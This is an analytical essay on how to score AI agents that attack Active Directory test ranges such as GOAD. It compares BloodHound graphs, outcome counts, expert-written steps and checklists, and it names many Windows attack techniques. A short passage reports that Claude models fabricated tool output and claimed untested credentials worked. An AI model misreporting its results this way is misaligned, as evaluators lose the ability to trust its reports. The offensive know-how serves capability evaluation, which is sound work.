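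BloodHound took longer to cover relay attacks on NTLM, an older Windows logon protocol. In a relay attack, the attacker gets a computer or user to log on to a machine the attacker controls and forwards the exchange to another server, which then accepts the attacker as the victim. *The Renaissance of NTLM Relay Attacks* (Shamir, 2025) calls this the easiest way to compromise machines in a domain, but BloodHound had no edges for it until version 7. SpecterOps' *BloodHound (v7.1.0)* lists the edges as an early-access feature that needs SharpHound 2.6.0. SpecterOps was still refining them on 3 April 2025 (SpecterOps, *2025-04-03 Release Notes (v7.2.1)*, 2025) and made them generally available in version 7.3.0.

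SpecterOps has continued to add to BloodHound. Its *Release Summary* (2026) lists partial coverage of ESC14 in version 9.5.1 (29 July 2026) and support for the certificate authority settings behind ESC11 and ESC16 in version 9.10.0 (16 November). The summary lists nothing that would fill the gaps for patches, stray passwords or reachability.

For direct scoring, this means the answer key changes with the version of BloodHound. Suppose an agent relayed a logon on a GOAD machine in 2024. It took an off-graph step, one that works in the range but has no edge in the reference graph. The same attack now matches an edge, even though the range hasn't changed, because SpecterOps changed what BloodHound models.

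### GOAD's planted weaknesses

GOAD can be used to estimate how much of a test network a default graph covers, because its creator, Cyril Servières (mayfly277), has published a list of what he planted. The list, in *Game Of Active Directory v2*, has 31 items and ends with an ellipsis. dos Santos adds that the trust between GOAD's two forests has its SID filtering partly disabled. SID filtering is the check that stops an account in one forest from claiming an identity in the other.

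The table's categories are this reference's own, based on a comparison of those two lists with SpecterOps' documentation of edges and node properties. "Edge" means pathfinding can use the weakness, "property" means the graph stores a sign of it on a node, and "absent" means a default collection has neither.

| Weakness in GOAD | In the graph | What represents it, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
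| Rights to reset passwords or change other objects | Edge | ForceChangePassword, GenericAll, GenericWrite |
| Shadow credentials (adding a logon key to another account) | Edge | AddKeyCredentialLink |
| Constrained delegation (a service may act for users towards named services) | Edge | AllowedToDelegate |
| Unconstrained delegation, and PrinterBug, which forces a machine to log on elsewhere | Edge | CoerceToTGT |
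| Certificate weaknesses ESC1 and ESC3 | Edge, since 2024 | ADCSESC1, ADCSESC3 |
| NTLM relay, unsigned file-sharing connections, ESC8 | Edge, in recent versions | The four CoerceAndRelayNTLM edges |
| Escalation from a child domain to its parent | Edge | SameForestTrust |
| Partly disabled SID filtering between forests | Edge | SpoofSIDHistory |
| Kerberoasting | Property | Service principal names |
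| AS-REP roasting (guessing the password of an account that skips pre-authentication) | Property | Do Not Require Pre-Authentication |
| Password in an account's description | Property | Description |
| Certificate weakness ESC2 | Property | The certificate template's settings |
| Passwords reused between computers | Absent | Comparison of local password hashes |
| Passwords identical to usernames | Absent | The passwords |
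| Anonymous access to a file share and to the list of users | Absent | Share contents, and a node for an attacker without an account |
| Capturing logons with Responder | Absent | Position on the network |
| Zerologon, noPac, PrintNightmare, Certifried, Drop the MIC, PetitPotam without an account | Absent | Installed updates |
| KrbRelayUp, a local privilege escalation | Absent | Separate nodes for ordinary and administrator access |
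| Web server that accepts a malicious upload | Absent | The application's behaviour |
| SQL Server: running commands, impersonation, linked servers | Mostly absent | The database's own permissions |

Three of the 31 items describe the lab's set-up, such as the presence of Windows Defender. More than half of the remaining 28 appear in the graph as neither an edge nor a property. The graph doesn't necessarily miss the same share of routes to Domain Admins, because some of the absent items, such as anonymous listing of users, give an attacker information but no control, and the items differ in how many routes they open.

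GOAD also has unusually many vulnerabilities. According to Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD*, the main labs are for practising many techniques and would be too easy as a challenge. A real network may have a higher or lower ratio of unpatched flaws to dangerous permissions. OWASP's *Game of Active Directory*, an entry in a registry of deliberately vulnerable systems, dates the last contribution to March 2026. Because the lab changes, an evaluator needs to repeat the comparison for the installed version.

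Some of GOAD's attack paths appear in full on the BloodHound graph. In a later walkthrough, mayfly277 uses a BloodHound query to show the lab's planted permissions. Tywin can change Jaime's password, Jaime can write to Joffrey's account, and Joffrey can rewrite the permissions on Tyrion's. An evaluator can score an agent on that chain without adding anything to the graph.

### Turning properties into edges

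The easiest gaps to fill are those where BloodHound already stores the relevant fact as a property rather than an edge. SpecterOps similarly divides BloodHound's findings into list-based findings, such as misconfigurations, which concern one account or computer, and relationship-based findings, which concern a pair where one can compromise the other. Turning a property into an edge requires identifying who can exploit the misconfiguration.

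BloodHound already adds a single edge to the graph when it finds a certain combination of certificate settings and permissions. SpecterOps' *ADCSESC1* lists the conditions for one such edge. The account must have permission to enrol on a certificate template and enrolment rights at a certificate authority that publishes the template. The template must let the applicant name someone else as the certificate's subject, and the certificate must be valid for logging on.

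An evaluator could write a similar rule for Route C in the invented domain, where Ana's way to Domain Admins runs through the crackable password of svc-sql:

*For every account u that has a service principal name and a password that the evaluator can crack within a stated limit, add an edge from Domain Users to u.*

The rule starts at Domain Users, the group that contains every ordinary user in the domain, because any of them can request the ticket. Ariadne's graphs came with crackable accounts already labelled, but on a live range the evaluator has to find them.

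The new edge's starting node affects the scores. If the evaluator draws the edge directly from Ana to svc-sql, Route C has two edges and becomes the shortest route, so Route B, with three edges, has an excess length of one. If the edge starts from Domain Users, Route C also needs a MemberOf edge, which brings it to three edges. It then ties with Route B, whose excess length is zero. Because the attack is the same in both graphs, an evaluator who extends the graph does better to count actions than edges, or at least to give memberships a length of zero.

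A password audit can supply the facts that the rule needs. NetSPI's tool takes the domain's password hashes and a cracking program's results, and looks for blank passwords, reused passwords, passwords that resemble the username, and common patterns such as months and seasons. It also flags kerberoastable accounts whose passwords were cracked, and reports whether a cracked account belongs to Domain Admins or is on an escalation path. NetSPI built the tool to help testers report their findings, but an evaluator could add the same results to the graph as edges.

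Reused passwords need a slightly different rule, because the relationship holds among a set of machines. If thirty workstations share a local administrator password, and Windows lets that account log on over the network, then control of any one gives control of the other twenty-nine. Connecting each workstation directly to every other takes 30 × 29 = 870 edges. The evaluator can instead add a node for the shared password, with an edge to it from each workstation and an edge back. That takes 60 edges, but a move between two workstations then counts as two hops.

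If a shared file contains a password, the evaluator adds an edge from the group that can read the file to the account that uses the password. The evaluator can do the same for a password in an account's description, but has to read the description to find it, because BloodHound stores that text without determining whether any of it is a password.

### OpenGraph and other systems

Database and application links need new data. Since version 8.0, BloodHound has accepted nodes and edges of any kind through its OpenGraph feature. According to Help Net Security's *BloodHound 8.0 debuts with major upgrades in attack path management*, users can load data from systems such as GitHub, the data platform Snowflake, and SQL Server. A collector for each system writes its permissions to a file, which BloodHound adds to the graph.

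Two community collectors bear directly on Windows ranges. MSSQLHound covers SQL Server, and ConfigManBearPig covers Microsoft's Configuration Manager (SCCM), which organisations use to install software on their computers. Chris Thompson wrote both. NetSPI gives an example of a path that needs both collectors as well as SharpHound:

1. A domain user has a login on a SQL server.
2. That login can act as another, more privileged login.
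3. The second login can connect to the server, which has an administrator-level link to a database on a second machine.
4. Through the link, the attacker can run commands on the second machine.
5. The second machine has the right to assign any permission in Configuration Manager.

SharpHound's data contains the user at the start and the second machine near the end, but nothing that connects them. An evaluator who loaded only that data would see an agent appear on the second machine for no recorded reason. With all three datasets loaded, the graph has an edge for each of the agent's hops. The same collector could represent GOAD's impersonation settings and linked servers, which the default graph lacks.

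Nodes from different systems have to match for a path to cross between them. SpecterOps (2026) added a feature in March that can create an edge when attributes such as an email address, username or hostname agree. But a shared username doesn't prove that two accounts belong to the same person or accept the same password. A false match would create a route that no agent could follow, and a missed match would break a path in the graph that works in the range. Kohler acknowledges this limit, saying that BloodHound can show cross-platform paths where the connecting relationships are "present and modeled".

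### Adding software flaws and network access

Researchers have long had a separate family of attack graphs for software flaws. MulVAL, the best-known tool for building them, combines a list of each machine's vulnerabilities with a description of which machines can connect to which. It then applies rules, such as the rule that an attacker who controls one machine can take control of a second if the first can reach a service on the second that has a flaw allowing code execution.

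Joining such a graph to BloodHound's is simple in principle, because both have a node for each computer. Suppose WS2 in the invented domain has an unpatched flaw, and the agent can reach it from the machine where Ana is logged on. The evaluator adds an edge from that machine to WS2. If Dora is logged on to WS2, the agent can continue along the recorded HasSession edge to Domain Admins without using Ana's administrator rights.

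BloodHound's path search treats control of one node as enough to use any traversable edge that leaves it. But an attack may require two things at once that the agent gained in separate places, such as Ana's password and a position inside the server network, and a single path can't represent that.

A model based on what the agent controls can represent attack steps that require more than one account or machine. Let the state *s* be the set of accounts and machines that the agent controls. Each attack step *a* requires control of everything in the set pre(*a*) and gives the agent control of everything in the set add(*a*). The agent can take the step if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and its state then becomes *s* ∪ add(*a*). An ordinary BloodHound edge from *u* to *v* is the special case where pre(*a*) = {*u*} and add(*a*) = {*v*}.

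Tung and colleagues use a model of this type. Their state is a set of shells (command sessions), and each machine can have a privileged and an unprivileged one. Local privilege escalation is then an ordinary step that requires the unprivileged shell and adds the privileged one. Each step also has a list of the network connections it needs and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Scoring is still mechanical in this model. The evaluator replays the agent's steps in order and checks that each step's requirements have already been met. It can also easily decide whether the goal is reachable by adding whatever the available steps gain until nothing new appears. Finding the smallest number of steps is harder in general than finding a shortest path, but it should be manageable for a range with five machines.

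The data is a bigger problem than the mathematics. Tung and colleagues point out that MulVAL builds its graphs from existing vulnerability data without checking that the flaws can be exploited. A vulnerability scanner may list a flaw because the version number matches, even if a setting on the machine blocks the attack. An evaluator who imported the scanner's output would add routes to the graph that an attacker could not use.

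### Building the reference from the range itself

AEGIS avoids much of this problem by trying each exploit on the real machine. Tung and colleagues built it to plan exercises for human defenders, not to score agents. For the exercise where they tested it, experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths. AEGIS uses full access to every machine in the range, which an attacker lacks but an evaluator of agents also has.

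First, scripts run on every machine and record its software, services and open ports. Each machine then scans every other machine, which gives a directed graph of the connections that the firewalls allow. Next, a language model searches the internet for known flaws in each piece of software and for code that exploits them. The model also proposes up to five attacks on flaws in each machine's configuration, such as weak file permissions. For machines that seem to belong to users, it also suggests up to five forms of social engineering, such as phishing.

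A second agent then tests each exploit separately. It attacks from a machine in the same part of the network as the target, so that a firewall doesn't block an exploit that would otherwise work. For a local privilege escalation, it starts with an ordinary account on the target, as a real attacker might. To show that an exploit worked, the agent has to create a file in a specified place on the target, such as a folder that only an administrator can write to. AEGIS checks for the file through the software that runs the virtual machines instead of relying on the agent's report. Only exploits that pass go into the attack graph, together with their requirements and gains. Finally, AEGIS searches for complete paths by executing the steps on the range.

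Exercise participants rated AEGIS's paths as comparable to expert-written ones in perceived learning, engagement, believability and challenge. Tung and colleagues say the system cut preparation from months to days. The ratings support its use in training, but they don't measure whether the graph contains every route. An evaluator would need to know that before reporting that an agent had missed a route.

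The graph has gaps too, because an exploit qualifies only if it gives a remote shell, runs arbitrary code or extracts credentials. On Route A, the agent resets Ben's password and adds an account to Domain Admins, and neither action qualifies. An evaluator would therefore want BloodHound's graph for permissions and a tested graph for software flaws and reachability. The two would connect at the computers they share and at accounts whose credentials an exploit exposes.

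AEGIS used a language model, the open-weight Kimi K2, to propose the exploits, and this creates another risk. If the model that builds the reference misses a flaw, agents based on similar models may miss it too, and the score will look more complete than it is. A stronger agent that finds the flaw would get no credit.

### Judgment and testing

The main objection to adding edges is that each one depends on the evaluator's judgment. The evaluator has to decide how quickly a password must be crackable to count as weak, which file shares to search, and whether a matching hostname is enough to join two systems. If one evaluator allows only a short list of common passwords and another allows a week of cracking on fast hardware, Route C would exist only in the second graph. An evaluator who has watched an agent in earlier tests may also unintentionally add edges for the steps that agent tends to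 take.

The additions also take time. If every new range needs a password audit, several collectors and days of exploit testing, the evaluator will replace ranges less often, which makes memorisation a bigger risk.

But the evaluator can test whether an added edge works. For Route C, the evaluator starts from a clean snapshot with only Ana's account, requests the ticket, tries the stated list of passwords against it, and logs on as svc-sql with the recovered password. For a database link, the evaluator runs a harmless command on the second server and checks for its effect there. The evaluator then restores the range to its snapshot. An edge that passes such a test is better supported than most edges BloodHound draws from directory data alone, because BloodHound doesn't try those edges during collection.

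A successful attempt is stronger evidence about an edge than a failed one. OpenHands lost its shell eight times over its three runs in the AEGIS comparison and had to repeat the exploit each time, so one failed attempt is a poor reason to leave an edge out. An evaluator can run repeated trials and publish the success rate next to the edge. The record also needs to include the starting position, software versions and password list. SpecterOps notes that BloodHound's own edges have few properties beyond their two ends and a last-seen time, so this evidence will usually have to go in a separate file.

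Testing still leaves some choices to the evaluator's judgment. A test can show that a particular list cracks svc-sql's password, but the evaluator must decide whether that list is the right measure of weakness. Testing also doesn't help with a route that nobody thought to add, or show whether a defender would have noticed the step. The evaluator can settle the remaining choices before the first run and publish two scores, one against BloodHound's graph and one against the extended graph. If an agent reaches Domain Admins through svc-sql and scores only on the extended graph, readers can trace the difference to one added edge and decide whether they accept the password list used to justify it.

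## The case for scoring outcomes and expert-written steps instead

An agent that reaches Domain Admins through svc-sql controls the domain, whether or not the evaluator added an edge for that step. Some evaluators therefore score agents without the graph. They check what the agent controls at the end of a test. Those who also want to measure partial progress use a list of steps that experts wrote and tried out on the range.

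Certification exams for human penetration testers score outcomes. According to Happe and Cito, an exam typically gives the candidate a test network, a time limit of eight hours to a week, and a goal such as becoming a domain administrator or taking over four of five domain controllers. The candidate can take any route. The examiner doesn't have to decide which permissions amount to control, and a new version of BloodHound can't change the result.

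Happe and Cito avoided a fixed set of routes on GOAD partly because they judged the project's published diagram of attack paths too incomplete to serve as a baseline. GOAD's maintainers keep adding weaknesses to the lab.

### Counting accounts and machines

In January 2025, Happe and Cito ran their agent, Cochise, on GOAD six times for two hours each. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack, and GPT-4o chose and ran the commands. Newer models have long since outperformed both. An account counted as compromised only if the agent recovered its password in plain text or successfully used its ticket or password hash. A hash the agent captured but had not yet used counted as a lead, as did a writable file share or signs of an unpatched flaw. Three security experts read the logs to identify the compromised accounts and the leads.

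The agent took over between one and three accounts in each of the six runs. The eleven compromises in total covered only five different accounts, because the agent kept returning to the same ones. On average, it ended a run with 6.5 leads it hadn't followed up.

Happe and Cito stopped after two successive runs produced no new accounts or leads. This suggests that more runs of the same agent would have added little, but it doesn't show how much of GOAD remained unexplored. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) later ran Cochise with several models and counted the machines it took over. It took over one of GOAD's five machines with GPT-4o and two with GPT-5. Their own agent, PentestGPT v2, took over four.

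Counting compromised accounts requires no list of permitted routes, but it gives every account the same weight. In the invented domain, an agent that completes Route A scores one because it takes over only one new account, Ben's, even though it then controls the whole domain. An agent that cracks the passwords of three trainees scores three and may be no closer to the goal. The count could also jump from one to several hundred in a single action, because a domain administrator can copy the password data of every account.

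Machine counts have the same flaw. Three of GOAD's machines are domain controllers and two are ordinary servers, so an agent that has compromised two machines might control two domains or none. An evaluator can instead name the outcomes that matter before the test, such as control of each of the three domains, and report them separately.

### Evidence from the network's logs

An outcome score also needs proof that the outcome happened, and an agent's own report isn't enough. Dos Santos asked experts to review the findings that three Claude models reported after attacking GOAD without his attack framework, NeuroSploit. Between 28% and 47% of the findings were false. The models had invented a tool's output in 38% of these errors, treated an error message as success in 34%, and treated an untested credential as working in 28%.

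*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, avoids relying on such claims by scoring agents mainly from the network's records. It tested 18 American and Chinese models, each controlling an attacking machine on a live Active Directory network with no framework around the model. The scorers used network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors along with the agent's transcript, because a submitted list of edges lacks the evidence these records provide.

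Booz Allen divided the attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement, and control of the domain. Each model attacked both with and without a stolen credential, and the Kill Chain Attainment Score combined the results. Four models reached control of the domain at least once. A selection of the scores shows how little a combined number can convey about the outcome:

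| Model | Furthest stage reached | Attainment score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Control of the domain | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Credential access | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | Control of the domain | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lateral movement | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Credential access | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Initial access | 34 |

Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GLM-5.2 but didn't get as far, probably because a model that often completes the early stages can collect more points than one that occasionally completes them all. Points and furthest progress are both reasonable to measure, but a reader who wants to know which models can take over a domain needs the middle column.

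With general stages, nobody has to write a new list for each range, but the stages fit some Active Directory attacks poorly. On Route A, the agent moves from one account to another by using directory permissions and never needs to take over a second computer, so the scorer has to decide whether it skipped lateral movement or completed it. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells cyber security services and uses the report to argue for faster investment in them.

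### Expert-written steps

A list of steps written for one range can be much more detailed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for which SpecterOps designed and built ranges, has a range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that it finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Before that month, an evaluator who recorded only whether a model finished would have given every model a zero, but counting steps showed which models got further.

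Counting completed steps also shows how progress depends on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt and plotted completed steps against tokens used. The models were still completing more steps as they approached the limit, so a low score may partly reflect how many tokens the evaluator allowed.

An average step count can still hide the difference between attempts that finish and attempts that stall. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps across ten attempts. If the three finished attempts each count for all 32 steps, they account for 96 of that total, and the other seven averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview therefore did better mainly because it sometimes got past the point where attempts usually stalled. Readers can see this only if the evaluator publishes the completion rate next to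 the average.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before. These results apply to small networks with no active defenders, where the attacker already has access.

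To see how a step score behaves, suppose the designer of the invented domain has only Route B in mind and writes five steps:

1. Discover that Ana administers WS2.
2. Take control of WS2.
3. Obtain Dora's credential.
4. Log on as Dora.
5. Make a change that only a domain administrator can make.

Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the agent completes step *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator can count the completed steps, *C* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₅, or record the furthest step, *F*, which is the largest *i* for which *c*ᵢ = 1, or 0 if there is none. On Route B the two numbers rise together. An agent that follows Route A without looking at WS2 takes over the domain but completes only the last of the five steps, so *C* = 1 and *F* = 5.

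An agent that resets Ben's password and then runs out of time does worse, because it has completed no steps on either measure. Scoring against the BloodHound graph would have placed it two edges from the goal. Expert-written steps therefore give good partial credit to agents on the expected route and little or none to the rest. They also share a defect with path length, which is that each step counts as one however hard it is.

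### A checklist of planted weaknesses

Some evaluators instead count how many of a range's weaknesses the agent found. This suits a penetration test for a client, who wants to fix every weakness, not only those along the quickest route. Dos Santos scored his nine models this way. By his count, they covered 96% to 100% of his 14 categories of attack technique with NeuroSploit. The three Claude models he also tested without it covered only 21% to 54%.

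dos Santos defines coverage as the share of categories that the agent confirmed with raw output from a tool. His table of results marks each category as confirmed, attempted but incomplete, or not attempted. The percentages can be recalculated from those marks, first by counting only confirmed categories and then by giving half credit for attempts:

| Model | Confirmed | Attempted | Confirmed only | With half credit | Reported by dos Santos |
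|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 with NeuroSploit | 13 | 1 | 92.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 7 | 3 | 50.0% | 60.7% | 53.6% |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 3 | 5 | 21.4% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 2 | 3 | 14.3% | 25.0% | 21.4% |

Two of the reported figures match half credit, which contradicts the stated definition, and the other two match neither half credit nor that definition. Dos Santos reports medians over several runs, which might explain some of the mismatch. He gives the number of runs without the framework as three per model in one place and nine in another. The gap between models with and without NeuroSploit is large under either rule, so these problems affect the exact percentages more than the direction of the result.

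A more serious problem is that the checklist's 14 categories correspond to what NeuroSploit's 22 specialised Active Directory agents do. One category is the detection of persistence, meaning traces of an intruder's attempts to keep access. NeuroSploit has an agent for this. The three models without the framework were told to enumerate, attack and escalate privileges, with no mention of persistence, and all of them scored zero in that category.

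dos Santos also reports that NeuroSploit found 31 of 31 planted weaknesses when it ran on Opus 4.8. He appears to get the total of 31 from the tool's own findings, which include the same misconfiguration on different machines. His list of distinct weaknesses has 22 entries. The list by GOAD's creator also has 31 items, but it is a different list and includes flaws such as Zerologon and noPac, which are not among dos Santos's 14 categories. NeuroSploit didn't run its agent for those flaws because the initial scan had found no sign of them, and dos Santos's copy of the lab may have been patched against them. In any case, 100% here means all of dos Santos's categories and not everything GOAD's creator planted.

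An agent can also take over a domain with low coverage. In one of dos Santos's case studies, NeuroSploit took over a domain in 12.4 minutes. It mapped the domain, cracked a service account's password, used that account's permission over Domain Admins, and copied password data from the domain. Those actions fall into four of the 14 categories, so an agent that stopped there would control the domain with a coverage of 29%.

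Booz Allen's results give some outside support to dos Santos's main claim. Most models in its test stalled before taking over the domain when they worked alone, but a Claude Sonnet model with an attack framework rivalled Claude Mythos. Any outcome score therefore measures the model and framework together, and an evaluator who changes both at once can't tell which one made the difference.

### Graphs built from written solutions

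An evaluator can also build a graph from the walkthroughs that people write after solving a challenge. Schlör, Bohn and colleagues did this for seven deliberately vulnerable machines in *Towards Knowledge Graph-Grounded Evaluation of Agentic LLMs on Cybersecurity Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2026). The machines aren't Active Directory networks, but an evaluator could apply the method, BraceGreen, to a walkthrough of GOAD.

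The nodes in a BraceGreen graph are steps and commands, whereas BloodHound's are accounts and computers. Each step has a goal, such as finding out which services a machine runs, and edges to the command the original solver used and to other commands that would achieve the same result. The graph also records which earlier results each step requires. Where a solver had used a graphical program, Schlör and colleagues wrote an equivalent text command and checked it on a live machine.

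BraceGreen goes through the steps in order. At each one, it gives the agent the history so far and prompts it for the next command, the next goal, or the information it needs next. These three kinds of prompt help distinguish an agent that can't plan from one that plans correctly but gets the command wrong. A second language model, GPT-5.1, judges whether the answer is equivalent to one in the graph. If the agent keeps getting it wrong, BraceGreen supplies the correct answer and moves on.

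Supplying the answer avoids a problem that AISI had with Cooling Tower. This range tests attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office network and failed to complete it, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. On a BraceGreen test, the model would have been given the answer to the step that blocked it and then attempted the later ones.

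The drawback is that the result no longer measures an attack. Every agent reaches the end of the solution because BraceGreen moves it past the steps it fails. In command mode, an agent proposes a command and a judging model decides whether it would have worked. Schlör and colleagues suggest that future versions could compare the actual output of commands instead. They set the judging model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that it would give nearly the same verdict each time, but a consistent verdict can still be wrong.

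### Valid routes that the reference omits

BraceGreen accepts several commands for the same step, but its steps form a single sequence. A graph built from a written solution to Route B might accept three ways of obtaining Dora's credential from WS2 and still reject the reset of Ben's password. The other schemes handle that route differently. The table assumes that whoever prepared the reference knew about Route B but overlooked Ana's helpdesk rights.

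| Scheme | What it treats as truth | Credit for completing Route A |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts compromised | Working credentials for an account | One new account, Ben's |
| Expert-written steps | Completion of steps the designer verified | One step of five, the last |
| Checklist of planted weaknesses | Confirmed use of each weakness on the list | None for Ana's helpdesk rights |
| Graph of written solutions | Equivalence to an action in a solution | None for resetting Ben's password |

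All four would miss something that BloodHound records by default. An advocate of outcome scoring would answer that the evaluator should first check which agents control the domain and use the other measures only for those that don't. That protects the successful agent on Route A but doesn't help the one that ran out of time after resetting Ben's password.

How much this matters depends on the range. Deng and colleagues point out that capture-the-flag challenges are designed to have a single attack path, so a list of steps fits them well. GOAD was built to have many attack paths. A designer who wants to use a list on a Windows domain can remove the other routes, for instance by taking away Ana's helpdesk rights. Running BloodHound on the finished range would help find any that remain, even if the graph isn't used for scoring.

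Expert-written references can also branch. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, uses attack trees that record the preconditions and dependencies of each step. In the invented domain, such a tree would have one branch through Ben and another through WS2. An expert still has to think of every branch, which becomes more like writing an attack graph by hand as the range gains routes.

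### What an end result leaves unexplained

Two agents can fail at the same point for unrelated reasons. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts by five agents, 40 from each, on web challenges, single machines and GOAD. Two researchers independently classified the failures and then settled their disagreements.

Deng and colleagues attributed 42% of the failures to gaps in capability, where the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, used the wrong syntax, or misread the output. The other 58% were planning failures. Some agents forgot credentials they had found earlier, some committed to one route before looking for easier ones, and some kept gathering information without acting on it. To check the classification, the researchers gave one agent better tool documentation, and its completion rate on the web challenges rose from 27% to 38%.

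On GOAD, by contrast, 79% of failures persisted even with better tools. A developer who saw only that an agent had taken over one of five machines might reasonably have added more tools, which would have left most of those failures unfixed.

The logs from Happe and Cito's runs contain equally specific explanations for failure. The agent failed in 94% of its attempts to use one password-cracking program because it supplied hashes in the wrong format, so it could capture the right hashes and still gain nothing from them. In another case, the agent found a letter from Jon to Arya that mentioned "Needle". It recognised the two names but didn't connect them with accounts in the domain or try "Needle" as a password. Counting compromised accounts scores both failures the same as never finding the hash or the letter.

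A model may also stop because it refuses. When Booz Allen told models to attack stealthily, OpenAI's general model declined to help with escalating privileges or extracting credentials, while a version tuned for cyber security carried out the same task. An outcome score of zero for the general model would reflect its safeguards and wouldn't show whether it was able to do the task.

Scoring against a BloodHound graph wouldn't explain these failures either. It could show that an agent never got from WS2 to Dora, but not whether the agent overlooked her session, mishandled her credential, or refused to take it.

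### Revising the list after reading transcripts

Evaluators who use expert-written steps can respond to both problems by reading the transcripts. If an agent succeeds by an unexpected route, they add that route to the list and rescore the run. If it fails, they record the reason. The list improves with use, much as BloodHound does when SpecterOps adds an edge.

Evaluators can start looking for routes missing from the expert-written steps by comparing *C* and *F*. An agent that reaches the last step but misses most of the earlier ones has probably found another route. So has an agent that gains an account or machine not included in the steps, which evaluators should be able to see in the network's logs. Before adding the route, they can test it as they would an added edge and check that it doesn't depend on a fault in the set-up, such as a password the designers left behind by accident.

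Revising the list of steps unevenly can bias comparisons between models. Suppose an evaluator reads the newest model's transcripts closely, finds Route A, and adds two steps for it. An older model that reset Ben's password a year earlier still has a score of zero, so the gap between the two models looks larger than it is. The evaluator has to keep the old transcripts, rescore all of them whenever the list changes, and number each version of the list so that readers don't compare scores from different versions.

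Hindsight is another risk, because someone who knows which model did well may be quicker to accept its unusual steps as progress. Deng and colleagues reduced a similar risk by having two people classify each failure separately, and Happe and Cito had their experts discuss cases until they agreed. An evaluator can also define the required final outcome before the test and allow revisions only to the intermediate steps. A generous grader could then raise a failed agent's partial credit but couldn't turn its failure into a success.

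Reading also takes time. Happe and Cito needed three experts for six two-hour runs. A single attempt at The Last Ones can use 100 million tokens. Much of that is the same text processed repeatedly, but nobody is likely to read ten such attempts per model in full. People would instead read passages selected using the logs or a language model, and they could easily miss an unusual route that failed.

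Even an evaluator who reads the transcripts carefully will discover only the routes that some agent has tried. If no agent uses Ana's helpdesk rights, Route A won't appear in any transcript, and the evaluator will still believe that the domain has only one way in.

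## Edges that do not work, or no longer work

An invalid edge is one that appears in the reference graph but that nobody could use in the range at that moment. An evaluator who assumes the edge works will mark an agent down for taking a longer route, or for failing where success was impossible. A route missing from the graph causes the opposite mistake, because the agent gets no credit for something it did. Direct scoring depends on invalid edges being rare, or at least easy to find before the test.

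### Why a recorded edge can fail

The graph omits network reachability, so an AdminTo edge can work from one computer and fail from another. Suppose a firewall in the invented domain lets only helpdesk computers connect to WS2, and Ana's computer isn't one of them. The agent can't use her administrator rights on WS2 until it controls a helpdesk computer.

Endpoint protection, the security software on a machine, can block a HasSession edge while the user is still logged on. According to SpecterOps, a session doesn't guarantee that credentials are in memory, and the user must have logged on other than over the network. If security software stops an attacker from extracting the credential, the attacker may still be able to act as the user through a program the user is running. An evaluator who tests only one method could therefore delete an edge that works.

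Restrictions on accounts have a similar effect. Windows can limit an account's logons to certain hours, so an agent that resets Ben's password at night might have to wait until morning to log on as him. On Citrix virtual desktops, ordinary users must belong to an extra local group to connect directly, and SpecterOps offers a setting that makes BloodHound check for that group before drawing a CanRDP edge.

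The best-documented invalid edges depend on a permission that another rule overrides. The owner of a directory object can normally rewrite its permissions, and BloodHound's Owns and WriteOwner edges relied on this right. SpecterOps' *Do You Own Your Permissions, or Do Your Permissions Own You?* (2025) describes a customer who had turned on a setting that removes the right from most owners of computer objects, but whose graph still contained the attack paths that the setting had closed. Chris Thompson, who wrote it, had never heard of the setting and had assumed that owners always had the right.

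SpecterOps corrected the edges in BloodHound 7.1.0. The new logic also covers a second rule, which SpecterOps' *OwnsLimitedRights* explains. An administrator can list specific rights for whoever owns an object, and the owner then gets only those rights. Thompson reports that the change removed "a ton of false positives" for users who block owners' rights. Removing all the false positives requires the new versions of both SharpHound and BloodHound, so an evaluator who loads old collection files into the current BloodHound may keep some invalid edges.

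BloodHound can also show an edge that doesn't work because data is missing. A certificate authority can restrict who may request certificates on behalf of other users, which affects the ESC3 weakness planted in GOAD. SpecterOps documents that if SharpHound hasn't read those restrictions, BloodHound assumes there are none. This will usually be right, because there are none by default, but if a range designer added a restriction to block the attack, the graph could still contain an ADCSESC3 edge.

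### Incomplete and short-lived session data

SharpHound has used several methods to find sessions. One queries a computer for its logged-on users. Compass Security, a security firm that compared the methods, rated this one complete, but it needs administrator rights. Another method, which works with fewer rights on older systems, queries a server for the users who have connections open to it, then infers from each connection's address where the user is working. It misses users with no open connection. According to SpecterOps' *SharpHound* (2018), the server also returns each username without a domain, so SharpHound has to work out the domain and may get it wrong. In a range like GOAD, where each of the three domains has an account called Administrator, that could attach a session to the wrong account.

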